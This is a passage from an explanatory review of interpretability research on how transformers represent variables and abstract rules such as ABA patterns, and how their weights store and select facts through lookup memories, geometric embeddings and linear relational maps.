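The model learned the second ability at different times for different variables. After 14,500 training steps, it still failed completely on sums of two variables with b in second place, a position b had never occupied in training. It learned to handle these sums over the next 1,500 steps. In another training run, k lagged behind instead.

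Exoo and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests why the model might learn variables one by one. In a simplified version of the model, they show that a single training step adds approximately this matrix to the second layer's attention weights, along with a term for position:

x₁ ⊗ x₁ + x₂ ⊗ x₂ + …

Here each x is the copied name of one variable, and the matrix is an associative memory that stores every name as a match for itself. If the x vectors are perpendicular, each name matches only itself. But a new name perpendicular to all of them would score 0 even against itself, so the matrix holds a list of self-matching names rather than a general test of whether two names are the same.

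### Names that never occurred in training

Wu and colleagues tested new pairings by withholding 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers from training. A model trained on the rest did about as well as the original. But they report no test with new variable names, and their training programs used all 26 letters.

Other research suggests that new variable names would be a problem. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that solve logic problems, which earlier work had found to fail when the variables had names that never occurred in training. They fail partly because a model has a vector for each token it can write, and training pushes the vectors for unseen tokens together until they are nearly identical. The model can then hardly tell these tokens apart when it has to write one. Wu and colleagues' model writes only digits, so it would avoid this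 problem, but its attention heads would still have to match a name they had never processed. Lazić and colleagues got their models to handle unseen names by combining more varied training data, a small change to the architecture that makes copying easier, and freezing or resetting the token vectors.

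## How models represent abstract rules over arbitrary tokens

Some transformers fail on variable names they never saw in training, and earlier neural networks had a similar problem. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) argued that the standard networks of the 1990s could learn a rule for the items they trained on but could not extend it to others. In his simplest example, a network learns to copy the inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and then receives 1111. People usually answer 1111, but a network with a separate unit for each digit generally answered 1110.

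That answer fits the training data, in which the last digit was always 0. The network produces it because backpropagation, the usual training method, changes the weights leaving an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity. If the unit is always 0, those weights never change, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth. Training the fourth digit on another task didn't help either. Marcus trained a network to invert all 16 possible inputs (1110 becomes 0001) and to copy only those ending in 0, and it still could not copy 1111.

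The same problem arises when each word has its own unit. Marcus trained a recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". Given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket".

Infants seem to generalize abstract patterns to new syllables better than the recurrent network does. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to sequences that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", or an ABB pattern. The researchers then played sequences of new syllables and measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light near the speaker. The infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. For example, those who had heard ABA looked longer during "wo fe fe" than during "wo fe wo". The recurrent network failed a version of this task in which it had to predict the third syllable.

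Marcus allowed that neural networks can follow rules. If one unit holds the whole input as a single number, a connection with a weight of 1 copies any number. He claimed that networks which generalise this freely do so by implementing variables and operations on them.

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trace the failures to the way those networks coded their inputs. If each item is a vector of random numbers, every input unit is active for nearly every item, so training changes all the weights. They trained a network with one hidden layer to judge whether two vectors were the same, and tested it on vectors that never occurred in training. It was almost always right after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. They also give weights that would solve the problem for any two vectors a and b, by computing

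max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

for each pair of corresponding numbers and adding up the results. The total is zero only if the vectors are identical. Unlike the list of self-matching names that Exoo and colleagues found in a small transformer, this is a general test of sameness, though the existence of such weights doesn't show that the trained networks found them.

A recurrent network also learned to produce ABA sequences with new items, but it needed tens of thousands of training examples, while the infants needed two minutes.

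### One prompt through three stages

Large language models can pick up such a rule from a couple of examples in the prompt. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B prompts like this one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The first and third items match in both complete lines, so the answer is "ks". Under an ABB rule it would be "ixe". The researchers chose the tokens at random, so their meanings don't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

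Earlier research found induction heads in transformers, which look for a previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If "Ann loves pie" appears earlier in a text, an induction head can complete a second "Ann loves" with "pie". Induction heads can't solve this task, because "ks" and "ixe" occur only once and so have no earlier continuation to copy. Yang and colleagues propose that three other groups of heads produce the answer.

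Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the third item of each complete line. At the second "iac", the head's query matches the key at the first "iac". The head then copies the earlier token's position within its line, but not the word itself. The vector at the second "iac" now encodes "same as the first item", which we can call A. The vector at the second "ptest" also encodes A, although the two words are unrelated.

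Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the final "^", where the model has to predict the next token. They attend to the third items of the two complete lines and copy A from them. The model has then predicted that A comes next, but not which token A stands for. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use A to find the first item of the unfinished line, "ks", and copy it.

A is a pointer, much like "first drink" in the stories that Prakash and colleagues studied. It is also a fairly modest variable, because nothing in the unfinished line repeats yet and A can only mean "the first item" there. Yang and colleagues found further signs that position matters when they used four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads followed an item's position in its line more closely than they followed the variable before it. The scheme also needs a way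 to attach A to "ks", and Yang and colleagues assume that the model uses something like binding IDs.

### Changing the variable but not the word

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues needed prompts that differ in the variable but have the same answer:

| | Complete lines | Unfinished line | Answer | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks | A |
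| Source (ABB) | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks | B |

They copied one head's output at a time from the source run into the original run. If the output contains the word "ks", nothing should change. If it contains the variable B, the model should shift towards "ixe", which is the second item of the original's unfinished line. They measured this shift with the scores that the model gives to each possible next token before softmax:

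effect = (score of ixe − score of ks) after copying − (score of ixe − score of ks) before copying

As the proposal predicts, copying had this effect at the third items for some heads in early layers and at the final "^" for some heads in middle layers. To find retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished line, which changes the word but not the variable. The heads that responded were in later layers.

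The strongest single heads had effects of roughly 0.5 to 1.2. An effect of 1 multiplies the probability of "ixe" relative to "ks" by about 2.7, which usually won't reverse a confident answer, so the model must rely on several heads of each type. Disabling heads confirmed that the model needs all three types. When Yang and colleagues disabled the heads of any one type, strongest first, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the weakest heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

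The outputs of the first two groups of heads mainly reflected the variable but kept some information about the tokens. Part of those outputs, though, was the same for all tokens. A classifier that learned to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set.

Heads' scores as symbolic induction heads were almost uncorrelated with their scores as ordinary induction heads (correlation 0.11). Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families all had the three groups of heads. Four older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter puzzles, where "i j k" becomes "i j l", and in verbal analogies such as rich : poor. The verbal analogies relied on partly different heads, so a model may have several sets of heads that carry out the same strategy,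 rather than one set for every rule.

### Supplying the rule from another prompt

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) measured how often such copying changes the answer. Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, completes ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% of the time after ten. Copying the outputs of all three groups of heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy to 88%.

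Wessel also tried prompts with no examples, which give the model no way to work out the rule. On these prompts, the model followed ABA 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 of its 208 attention heads from ABA prompts raised this rate to 56%. The same two tokens could lead to either answer, depending on whether the copied outputs came from ABA or ABB prompts.

Some of this improvement might come from copying the answer word, because retrieval heads carry words and the paired prompts ended in the same two tokens. Retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 18%. Copying only the symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with different tokens, is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B with one example, this raised accuracy from 60% to 83%, the same as copying from a prompt with matching tokens. It had about two thirds of the effect of copying from matching tokens in Gemma, and about half in Qwen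 3 4B. The rule is therefore separable from the tokens in Llama, but only partly separable in the other two models.

Yang and colleagues had noticed that symbolic induction heads are mostly the same heads that produce function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. Wessel made one such vector for each rule by averaging head outputs over many prompts. Adding the ABA vector to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% with the retrieval heads disabled. So the vector can supply the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads, the last stage, to turn the rule into a word. This result calls for caution because Wessel had to add the vector at 25 times its natural strength, and at natural strength accuracy was only 2%.

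### Training models on the rule alone

Language models train on such varied text that it is hard to tell why they develop these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt has one complete example followed by the first two words of another, such as "cup fox cup pen hat", where the rule is ABA and the answer is "pen". The standard model, a 12-layer transformer with about 90 million parameters, developed three symbol abstraction heads, all in one early layer.

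To compare models, Li and Webb measured how far each one represents the rule separately from the tokens. They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The tokens cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference between the rules:

d = average for ABB − average for ABA

They then added d to the activations at the third token of new ABA prompts, in every layer, and subtracted it for ABB prompts. If "cup fox cup pen hat" now produces "hat" instead of "pen", the answer has flipped. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the model gives the other rule's answer.

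A high flip rate is good evidence that the model has a general representation of the rule and uses it, because d contains nothing about the particular tokens in the prompt. A low flip rate could mean that the model has no general representation, or that it has one that adding a vector at the third token does not change.

Flip rates depended heavily on how varied the training data was:

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
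|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Near 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that occur in only one role | Near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

The two rules were patterns of three items, ABA and ABB, while the ten rules were patterns of five, such as ABABA and ABCBB. The longer patterns may have contributed to the higher flip rate.

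### Correct answers without a general rule

The models trained on only 200 prompts also failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is expected. The models with small vocabularies are more interesting because Li and Webb measured their flip rates when the models reached 95% accuracy on new prompts. With 100 tokens and two rules, a model could answer almost every question correctly and still have a flip rate of 5%.

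A small vocabulary probably makes it practical to learn about particular tokens. With 50 tokens, there are 4,900 possible examples of the two rules, and each appears about 400 times in the 2 million training prompts. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible examples, so the training prompts cover at most 1% of them, and learning them one by one helps little.

The experiment with tokens that occur in only one role shows how such a shortcut can work. In the extreme case, half the tokens occurred only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model could then ignore the pattern and look only at the third token. The answer is the first item of the unfinished pair if that token belongs to the first group, and the second item if it belongs to the second group. Ordinary test prompts can't expose this shortcut, and accuracy on them was close to 100%. But when Li and Webb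 swapped the two groups, using A tokens as B and B tokens as A, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed.

Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when each token had appeared in only one role during training. They could use a token in a role where they had never seen it. This kind of transfer often failed for "hedgehog" in Kim and Linzen's experiment.

Yang and colleagues wrote that reliable success with arbitrary tokens is "already strongly suggestive" of some form of symbol processing. This inference seems reasonable for a language model with a very large vocabulary, but the small models show that it can fail.

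Models sometimes stop relying on shortcuts with further training. When Li and Webb trained the models with 50 or 100 tokens for longer, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer model took about 6.5 times as long to reach a high flip rate as to reach high accuracy. By contrast, the model that Wu and colleagues trained on variable assignments still used its line 1 shortcut at the end of training.

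A much smaller transformer, with two layers and half a million parameters, did not rely on the shortcut. It took longer to reach high accuracy, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity to learn the statistics of individual tokens.

### Networks without attention

Attention looks well suited to finding rules like ABA. The dot product of a query and a key can detect that two tokens are the same, and separate keys and values let a head find a token by one property and copy another. If the models needed these features, the transformer's design would partly explain their symbolic mechanisms.

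Li and Webb removed the features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate was still 100% when the queries, keys and values were identical, and when the feed-forward layers used different weights at each position. It fell only to about 90% when a small learned network replaced the dot product.

They also tested a multilayer perceptron without attention, which joins the vectors of all the tokens into one long vector and passes it through four hidden layers. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Varied data can therefore lead a network to represent a rule separately from its tokens, even if the architecture has no built-in operation for comparing tokens.

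Marcus's argument was about networks of this kind. With 10,000 tokens, the perceptron also passed the reversed test perfectly, whatever share of the tokens had appeared in only one role in training. If it had used a separate input unit for each token in each position, training would never have changed the weights for those new placements. It avoids this problem by using the same 64-number vector for a token in every position. But every token in the test had appeared in training, so the result does not show that the perceptron could apply the rule to a completely new token. The same is true of the language models, whose training data included the supposedly arbitrary tokens many times.

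### Pairing names with attributes

Li and Webb repeated parts of the study with a different task, in which a model reads two pairs of a name and an attribute, then one of the names, and has to answer with that person's attribute. For example, the correct answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". They swapped the average activations for questions about the first pair with those for questions about the second, instead of swapping the averages for the two rules. They estimated these averages from half of the names and tested them on the other half. They counted an answer as flipped if the model gave the other person's attribute.

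The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with all larger vocabularies. It fell from 100% to 44% as the share of tokens that appeared in training only as names or only as attributes rose from 0% to 100%. A transformer and a perceptron both reached 100% on varied data.

The exchange changes the activations only at the question, and it shows that the transformer uses a general signal there for "first pair" or "second pair". Li and Webb interpret the result as evidence for binding IDs, but the exchange does not test whether the model had marked each name and its attribute with the same tag while reading them.

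### A different way to apply the rule

The small transformers inferred the rule with symbol abstraction heads, as Llama does, but did not develop the other two groups of heads. Li and Webb propose that these models apply the rule by rotating the vector at the last token. In the early layers, this vector holds the A and B items of the unfinished pair in separate sets of directions. If the output is read from the B directions, the model can leave the vector unchanged under ABB, but under ABA it rotates the vector so that the A item moves into those directions.

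Probes support this account. In ABA prompts the A item is always the right answer, so a probe that finds the answer might only be detecting the role. To separate the two, Li and Webb tested probes trained on ABA prompts on ABB prompts, and vice versa. In the first five layers, the probes always identified the item in the role they were trained on, even though it was now the wrong answer. From the eighth layer on, they always identified the right answer. This shows that the information changes form between those layers, but because it is a probe result, it is weaker evidence that a rotation produces the change.

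Li and Webb suspect that a model needs more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, to develop symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but they have not tested this. They also do not know how the perceptron implements the rule. Because it has no separate vector for each token, they had to add d to its whole hidden state. A flip shows that this state contains a general representation of the rule, but not where the representation is or how later layers use it.

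## How trained weights store facts and relations

In the ABA prompts, the answer always appears in the text, but when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the answer has to come from its weights.

Researchers have proposed two accounts of how trained weights store facts. In the lookup account, the feed-forward layers act as a memory. They detect that the text is about France and its capital, and add a vector for "Paris" to the residual stream. In the geometric account, the vector for France already contains its capital, currency and language in different directions, and the feed-forward layers only select the relevant one. "Capital of" is therefore a single operation that works on any country in the geometric account, whereas in the lookup account it is only what many separate entries have in common.

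### Feed-forward layers as a lookup memory

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed the lookup account in 2021. In the summary that Li, Di and colleagues (2026) give in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, the keys of this memory detect patterns in the text, and its values contribute to the model's probabilities for the next token. A simple feed-forward layer with m hidden units computes

MLP(x) = σ(k₁ · x) v₁ + σ(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + σ(k_m · x) v_m

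Here x is the vector at one token, kᵢ is the list of weights leading into hidden unit i, and vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it. Suppose x contains both "France" and "capital of", and k₁ overlaps with both. The dot product of x and k₁ is then large, so the layer adds a large multiple of v₁, which points towards "Paris". The nonlinear function σ keeps the unit's output near zero when only one of the two is present. Without σ, the layer would be a linear associative memory, which often can't store facts whose keys are sums of a country and an attribute.

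If every fact had its own hidden unit, this memory would be very wasteful. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a million such facts contain about 20 million bits. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that language models store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, the facts would need about 10 million parameters, but with one unit per fact they would need 2 billion if each unit had an input vector and an output vector of 1,000 numbers each.

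Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show how a layer can do much better by spreading each fact over all the hidden units. They write down the weights directly instead of training them. Their layer computes

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A and G contain random numbers, so they hold no facts. B is an associative memory whose keys are the patterns of hidden activity that the original keys produce. Apart from an overall scale, the result is approximately

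MLP(x) ≈ (k₁ · x)² v₁ + (k₂ · x)² v₂ + …

where k₁ and v₁ are now the key and value of the first fact, and so on. Squaring the overlaps reduces interference. If two keys of length 1 have a cosine of 0.1, looking up one of them adds 1% of the other's value, compared with 10% in the linear memory.

Garcia and colleagues prove that this layer stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F when the keys and values point evenly in all directions. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the parameter count of any method must grow at least this fast. An earlier construction by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues came close to this rate in theory, but in experiments it needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version of Garcia and colleagues' construction. That version needed about 6 to 10 times as many as a layer trained in the usual way, so trained layers still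 store facts more efficiently than either construction.

A layer inside a transformer also has to work with inexact keys, because attention mixes in some information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing layers into a small transformer and found that, even when a layer stored every fact correctly, the transformer could use the facts only if the right answer scored clearly higher than the alternatives. When it could use them, they could replace the layer with one containing revised facts, and the transformer used the new facts without further training.

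They also prove that one can rewrite any feed-forward layer as a lookup memory over a set of examples, as long as the examples are varied enough. The rewriting works whatever the weights are, even for a layer that stores no facts and only selects among those in its input, so it doesn't prove the lookup account.

### Putting the answers in the embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues study such a selector. In their setting, N subjects each have one answer for each of R relations. A subject's embedding, the learned vector that represents it at the input, consists of R blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the subject's answer. Attention combines this embedding with the vector for the relation, and the feed-forward part lets through only the block for that relation.

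The codes are lists of 1s and −1s. They can be short because N codes of length 6 log₂ N can all be different enough for the network to tell them apart. The embedding therefore needs only

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

numbers. With 8 relations and 4,096 subjects, that is 577. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 48.

Each subject has its own embedding, so the table of embeddings grows with the number of subjects. The part of the network that does the computing stays small, but Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup memory.

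### Three people and two relations

Suppose a network has to store six facts:

| | Born in | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Paris | Rome |
| Pete | Rome | Oslo |
| Tim | Oslo | Paris |

Let the code for Paris be (1, 1), for Rome (1, −1) and for Oslo (−1, 1). The answer is the city whose code has the highest dot product with the network's output.

In the lookup version, the input has one number for each person and one for each relation, which is 1 if the question mentions it and 0 if not. There are six hidden units, one per fact, and each computes

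max(0, person + relation − 1)

For "Where does Ann live?", the unit for Ann and "lives in" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. All other units give 0, including those that match only the person or only the relation. The active unit's outgoing weights are (1, −1), so the answer is Rome.

In the geometric version, Ann's embedding is (1, 1, 1, −1), which is the code for Paris followed by the code for Rome. Each relation sets a penalty p for each block: 0 for the block it needs and 2 for the other. Two hidden units then process each number z in the embedding, and the network subtracts the second from the first:

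max(0, z − p) − max(0, −z − p)

If p is 0, this returns z unchanged. If p is 2, both terms are 0, because z is always 1 or −1. The relation "lives in" blocks the first half of Ann's embedding and lets the second half through, so the output is (1, −1), which again represents Rome.

The table counts the nonzero numbers, leaving out the city codes, which both versions share. The last two columns assume 1,000 people who were born and live in the same three cities.

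| | Lookup, 3 people | Geometric, 3 people | Lookup, 1,000 people | Geometric, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for people | 3 | 12 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Vectors for relations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feed-forward weights | 30 | 24 | 10,000 | 24 |
| Total | 35 | 38 | 11,002 | 4,026 |

Both totals grow in proportion to the number of people. The lookup total grows faster here mainly because it uses a whole unit for each fact, which a construction like that of Garcia and colleagues avoids. The more important difference is that the lookup version needs two new hidden units for every new person, whereas the geometric selector has 24 weights however many people there are.

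Only the geometric version represents the relation separately from its members. Its 24 feed-forward weights contain nothing about Ann, Pete or Tim and would work for anyone whose embedding has the same layout. In the lookup version, "lives in" appears in three units, each of which also requires a particular person, so no part of the network represents living somewhere in general. The geometric relation still depends on how its members are embedded, because training has to put every person's home in the same block of the embedding.

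Trained lookup memories may separate the two a little more than this example suggests. Li and colleagues analyse a simple attention model with fixed embeddings. With ordinary gradient descent, it learns which answers fit the relation before it learns which fit the subject, because each relation occurs in more training examples than each subject. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, learning about the subjects takes roughly twice as long. Such a model would learn that the answer is a capital before learning which one. But this only narrows down the possible answers and doesn't let the model find the capital of a new country.

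### A selector that works on new facts

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training produces the geometric solution. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations with randomly chosen answers. Embeddings of 128 numbers were enough to learn every fact. When they froze the subjects' embeddings at random values, which forced the networks to store the facts elsewhere, learning 16 relations required embeddings of 512 numbers.

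They then kept the feed-forward layer at a fixed size and varied the number of subjects. With learned embeddings, the required embedding size grew by a constant amount each time the number of subjects doubled, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, the required size roughly doubled each time.

To find out what the feed-forward layer had learned, they gave every subject a new random answer for every relation. They used the trained network to find which directions in the embeddings held the answers for each relation, then computed new embeddings with the new answers in those directions, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The network then answered many of the new questions correctly without any training on them. A layer that had stored the old facts could not have done this, and in the networks trained with frozen random embeddings, accuracy on the new facts was close to chance.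 The network already knew the answer words, though, so the experiment only tests new pairings of subjects and answers.

Ravfogel and colleagues also edited single answers inside the network. This changed its prediction for the edited relation but mostly left its predictions for the subject's other relations unchanged.

Networks whose embeddings were too small made the mistakes expected from a faulty selector. With 16 relations and 48 numbers per embedding, a network got 59% of the facts right. In 84% of its errors, it gave a different fact about the right subject, like naming Ann's birthplace when asked where she lives. For a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, only 39% of errors were of this kind.

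### The cost of chained relations

A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" chains two relations. With R relations, there are Rᵏ possible k-step questions about each person, so 8 relations and 4 steps give 4,096 questions.

Ravfogel and colleagues give three ways to build a transformer that answers all of them:

| Method | Layers | Embedding size grows with | Feed-forward width grows with |
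|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each step | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| Store every chain in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

To answer directly, the model needs either a large lookup memory or embeddings that grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable, although their bound does not fully settle the case of embeddings of intermediate size. Writing out the intermediate answers removes the requirement, because once the model has written the wife's name, it can use her embedding, which contains her mother's name.

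In their experiments, a one-layer transformer answered four-step questions about 2,048 subjects and 16 relations almost perfectly when it wrote out the steps. When it did not write them out, accuracy fell sharply as the number of relations or steps increased.

### Learning a map from its edges

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found a case where a transformer follows long chains without writing out the intermediate steps. They used graphs in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The model memorised which nodes in the graph are next to each other. They also trained it to name the first node after the centre when given the end of a path. They did this for 75% of the paths and tested the model on the rest.

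If the model had stored the edges as a lookup table, it would have had to follow each path back one edge at a time, for up to ten steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this should be extremely hard to learn, because the training signal gives no information about the steps in between, and a partly correct sequence of lookups is rewarded no more than a random one. Yet on some graphs, including ones with tens of thousands of nodes, the model reached 100% accuracy on paths that had never appeared whole in training.

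The model could answer questions because nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, even if they were never next to each other in the training data. It only needed to find the neighbour of the centre whose embedding was most similar to that of the path's end.

This result is consistent with the storage demands of chained relations. Each path leads back to the centre in only one way, so the embedding of its end has to store a single answer rather than one for each of many possible chains. The map also has no equivalent of a selector, because the graph has only one relation, adjacency. The result shows that embeddings can store facts, but not that a network can separate one relation from another.

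Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it hard to explain why training produces a map. A map appeared even when the model trained only on edges, so questions about paths aren't needed to produce one. On small graphs, the same networks could also store the edges as a lookup table. They memorised all the edges when their embeddings were frozen, and gradient descent found this solution in about two steps, compared with about 100 for the map. In a simpler two-layer model, the researchers trace the map to a tendency of training to strengthen the broadest patterns in the graph, but they leave the question open for transformers.

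### One linear map per relation

These experiments used small networks or artificial facts. For pretrained language models, much of the evidence comes from a method by Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether a single linear map, plus a constant, could replace everything a model does between reading a subject and naming the answer:

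answer vector ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in an early or middle layer. The answer vector is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". To find W, the researchers measured how small changes to s affect the answer vector and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. The constant b comes from the same examples, and β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the changes. W summarises the combined effect of many layers and is not equal to any single matrix in the model.

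They tried this on 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for more than half of the subjects. For others it failed, even though the model answered correctly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

Editing experiments also give some causal evidence for the maps. The researchers used the inverse of W to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the answer to be "guitar", then put the changed vector into the model. In general, the better a map predicted the model's answers, the more often such edits worked.

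The subject's vector can hold a fact even when the model answers incorrectly. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked it to complete the same sentence. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the map to the subject's vector produced the true answer 54% of the time.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with the 28 relations whose subjects are named things such as people and countries. In 20 of these relations, the maps agreed with the model for more than half of the subjects. Agreement was 88% for the capitals of countries and 7% for people's fathers. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and scale for each relation using the same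 subjects they scored the map on. The test also covers only the first token of the answer. For the university a person attended, the model's first token was just "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

Linearity also depends on the model. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, from a sentence alone, how a model would answer a question about it. For questions about tense, the probes closely matched the answers of Llama 3.1 8B but were much less accurate for Gemma 2 2B. The results also varied with the layer and, in different ways, with the wording of the question.

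### Relations or properties?

A linear map that works on new subjects may represent a specific, reusable relation, or it may extract a more general property of the subject, such as a country associated with it. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. The occupation map was more accurate on character traits than the map made for them. Maps for relations without a common property usually failed on each other's subjects.

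Because the maps overlap so much, Christ and colleagues could compress them by training a small network to build each map from a vector for the relation. The network did better than the original maps with fewer than a million numbers, while storing 47 maps separately takes about 788 million. It could also build maps for arithmetic relations it had not trained on, such as adding a particular number, with an average accuracy of 96%. For ordinary relations, it succeeded only when it had trained on one that was nearly the same.

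Rohweder and colleagues found further evidence that the maps depend mainly on the subject. They measured what a model predicts after each subject and the neutral phrase "is known for", which mentions no relation. The results indicated fairly well which relations would have accurate linear maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74 in OLMo and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. They conclude that a relation is easy to decode when its answers are prominent in the subjects' vectors. For example, a country's capital is more prominent in the country's vector than a person's father is in the person's vector.

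Yet the maps also contain something specific to the relation. To separate the two parts of the formula, Rohweder and colleagues used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the right answer for 12. When they kept its constant b but replaced its W with the one from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 capitals. The constant alone gave none. In this case, W seems to bring out cities that the model associates with the country, and b determines which kind of city the model names.

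This resembles the toy selector, in which a small vector for the relation picks out one of the answers already in the person's vector. The reverse exchange worked less well, with 8 largest cities instead of 12. The model itself answered both questions correctly for all 22 countries. The linear formula therefore describes only part of how the model distinguishes the two relations.

### Both accounts in the same model

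In a large language model, lookup and selection may be successive stages. Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps did much worse on the subject's original embedding than on its vector a few layers later, so the early layers must add information that the embedding lacks. A name like "Miles Davis" consists of several tokens, and neither "Miles" nor "Davis" alone is enough to determine which instrument he played.

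Rohweder and colleagues draw on earlier research by Geva, Kevin Meng and others to suggest a way to combine the two accounts. As the model processes a name, feed-forward layers look up many facts about the subject and add them to the vector at the name's last token. Information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt separately, and attention heads there extract the fact that matches the relation. The first stage is a lookup memory whose keys are names rather than subject-relation pairs. The second is a selector, but it uses attention rather than a feed-forward layer. Ravfogel and colleagues show that attention heads can also select the fact in their theoretical model.

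Some mistakes look like failures of the first stage. When Rohweder and colleagues examined what OLMo associates with the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word. They attribute this to Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. The model seems to have retrieved facts about the firm from the last name, despite the first name.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the result of the first stage in larger models. They trained linear probes to predict the answer's output vector from the subject's vector, then tested them on subjects not used in training. In three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the probes predicted the answer's first token correctly for 53% to 55% of the Wikipedia and Wikidata facts that the models could recall. Always guessing the most common answer was correct 14% to 18% of the time. The probes were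 most accurate about three quarters of the way through the layers.

This fits the geometric account but is weaker evidence than the frozen-selector experiment. The probes show that many answers can be read linearly from a subject's vector, and the edits by Hernandez and colleagues show that changing this vector changes the model's output. Neither shows that a large model has a selector it could apply unchanged to a new set of facts. The direct evidence for such a selector still comes from one-layer networks trained on random answers.

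## Reversing, chaining and editing stored facts

A database can store "Ann's mother is Eve" as a single record. A program can find the record from either name, join it to the record of Eve's birthplace, and correct it once for every later use. With facts stored in a language model's weights, one or more of these operations often fails. The problem can be in storage, when the weights don't hold the fact in a form that can answer the question, or in retrieval, when the weights hold the fact but the model doesn't retrieve it.

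### Facts that work in one direction

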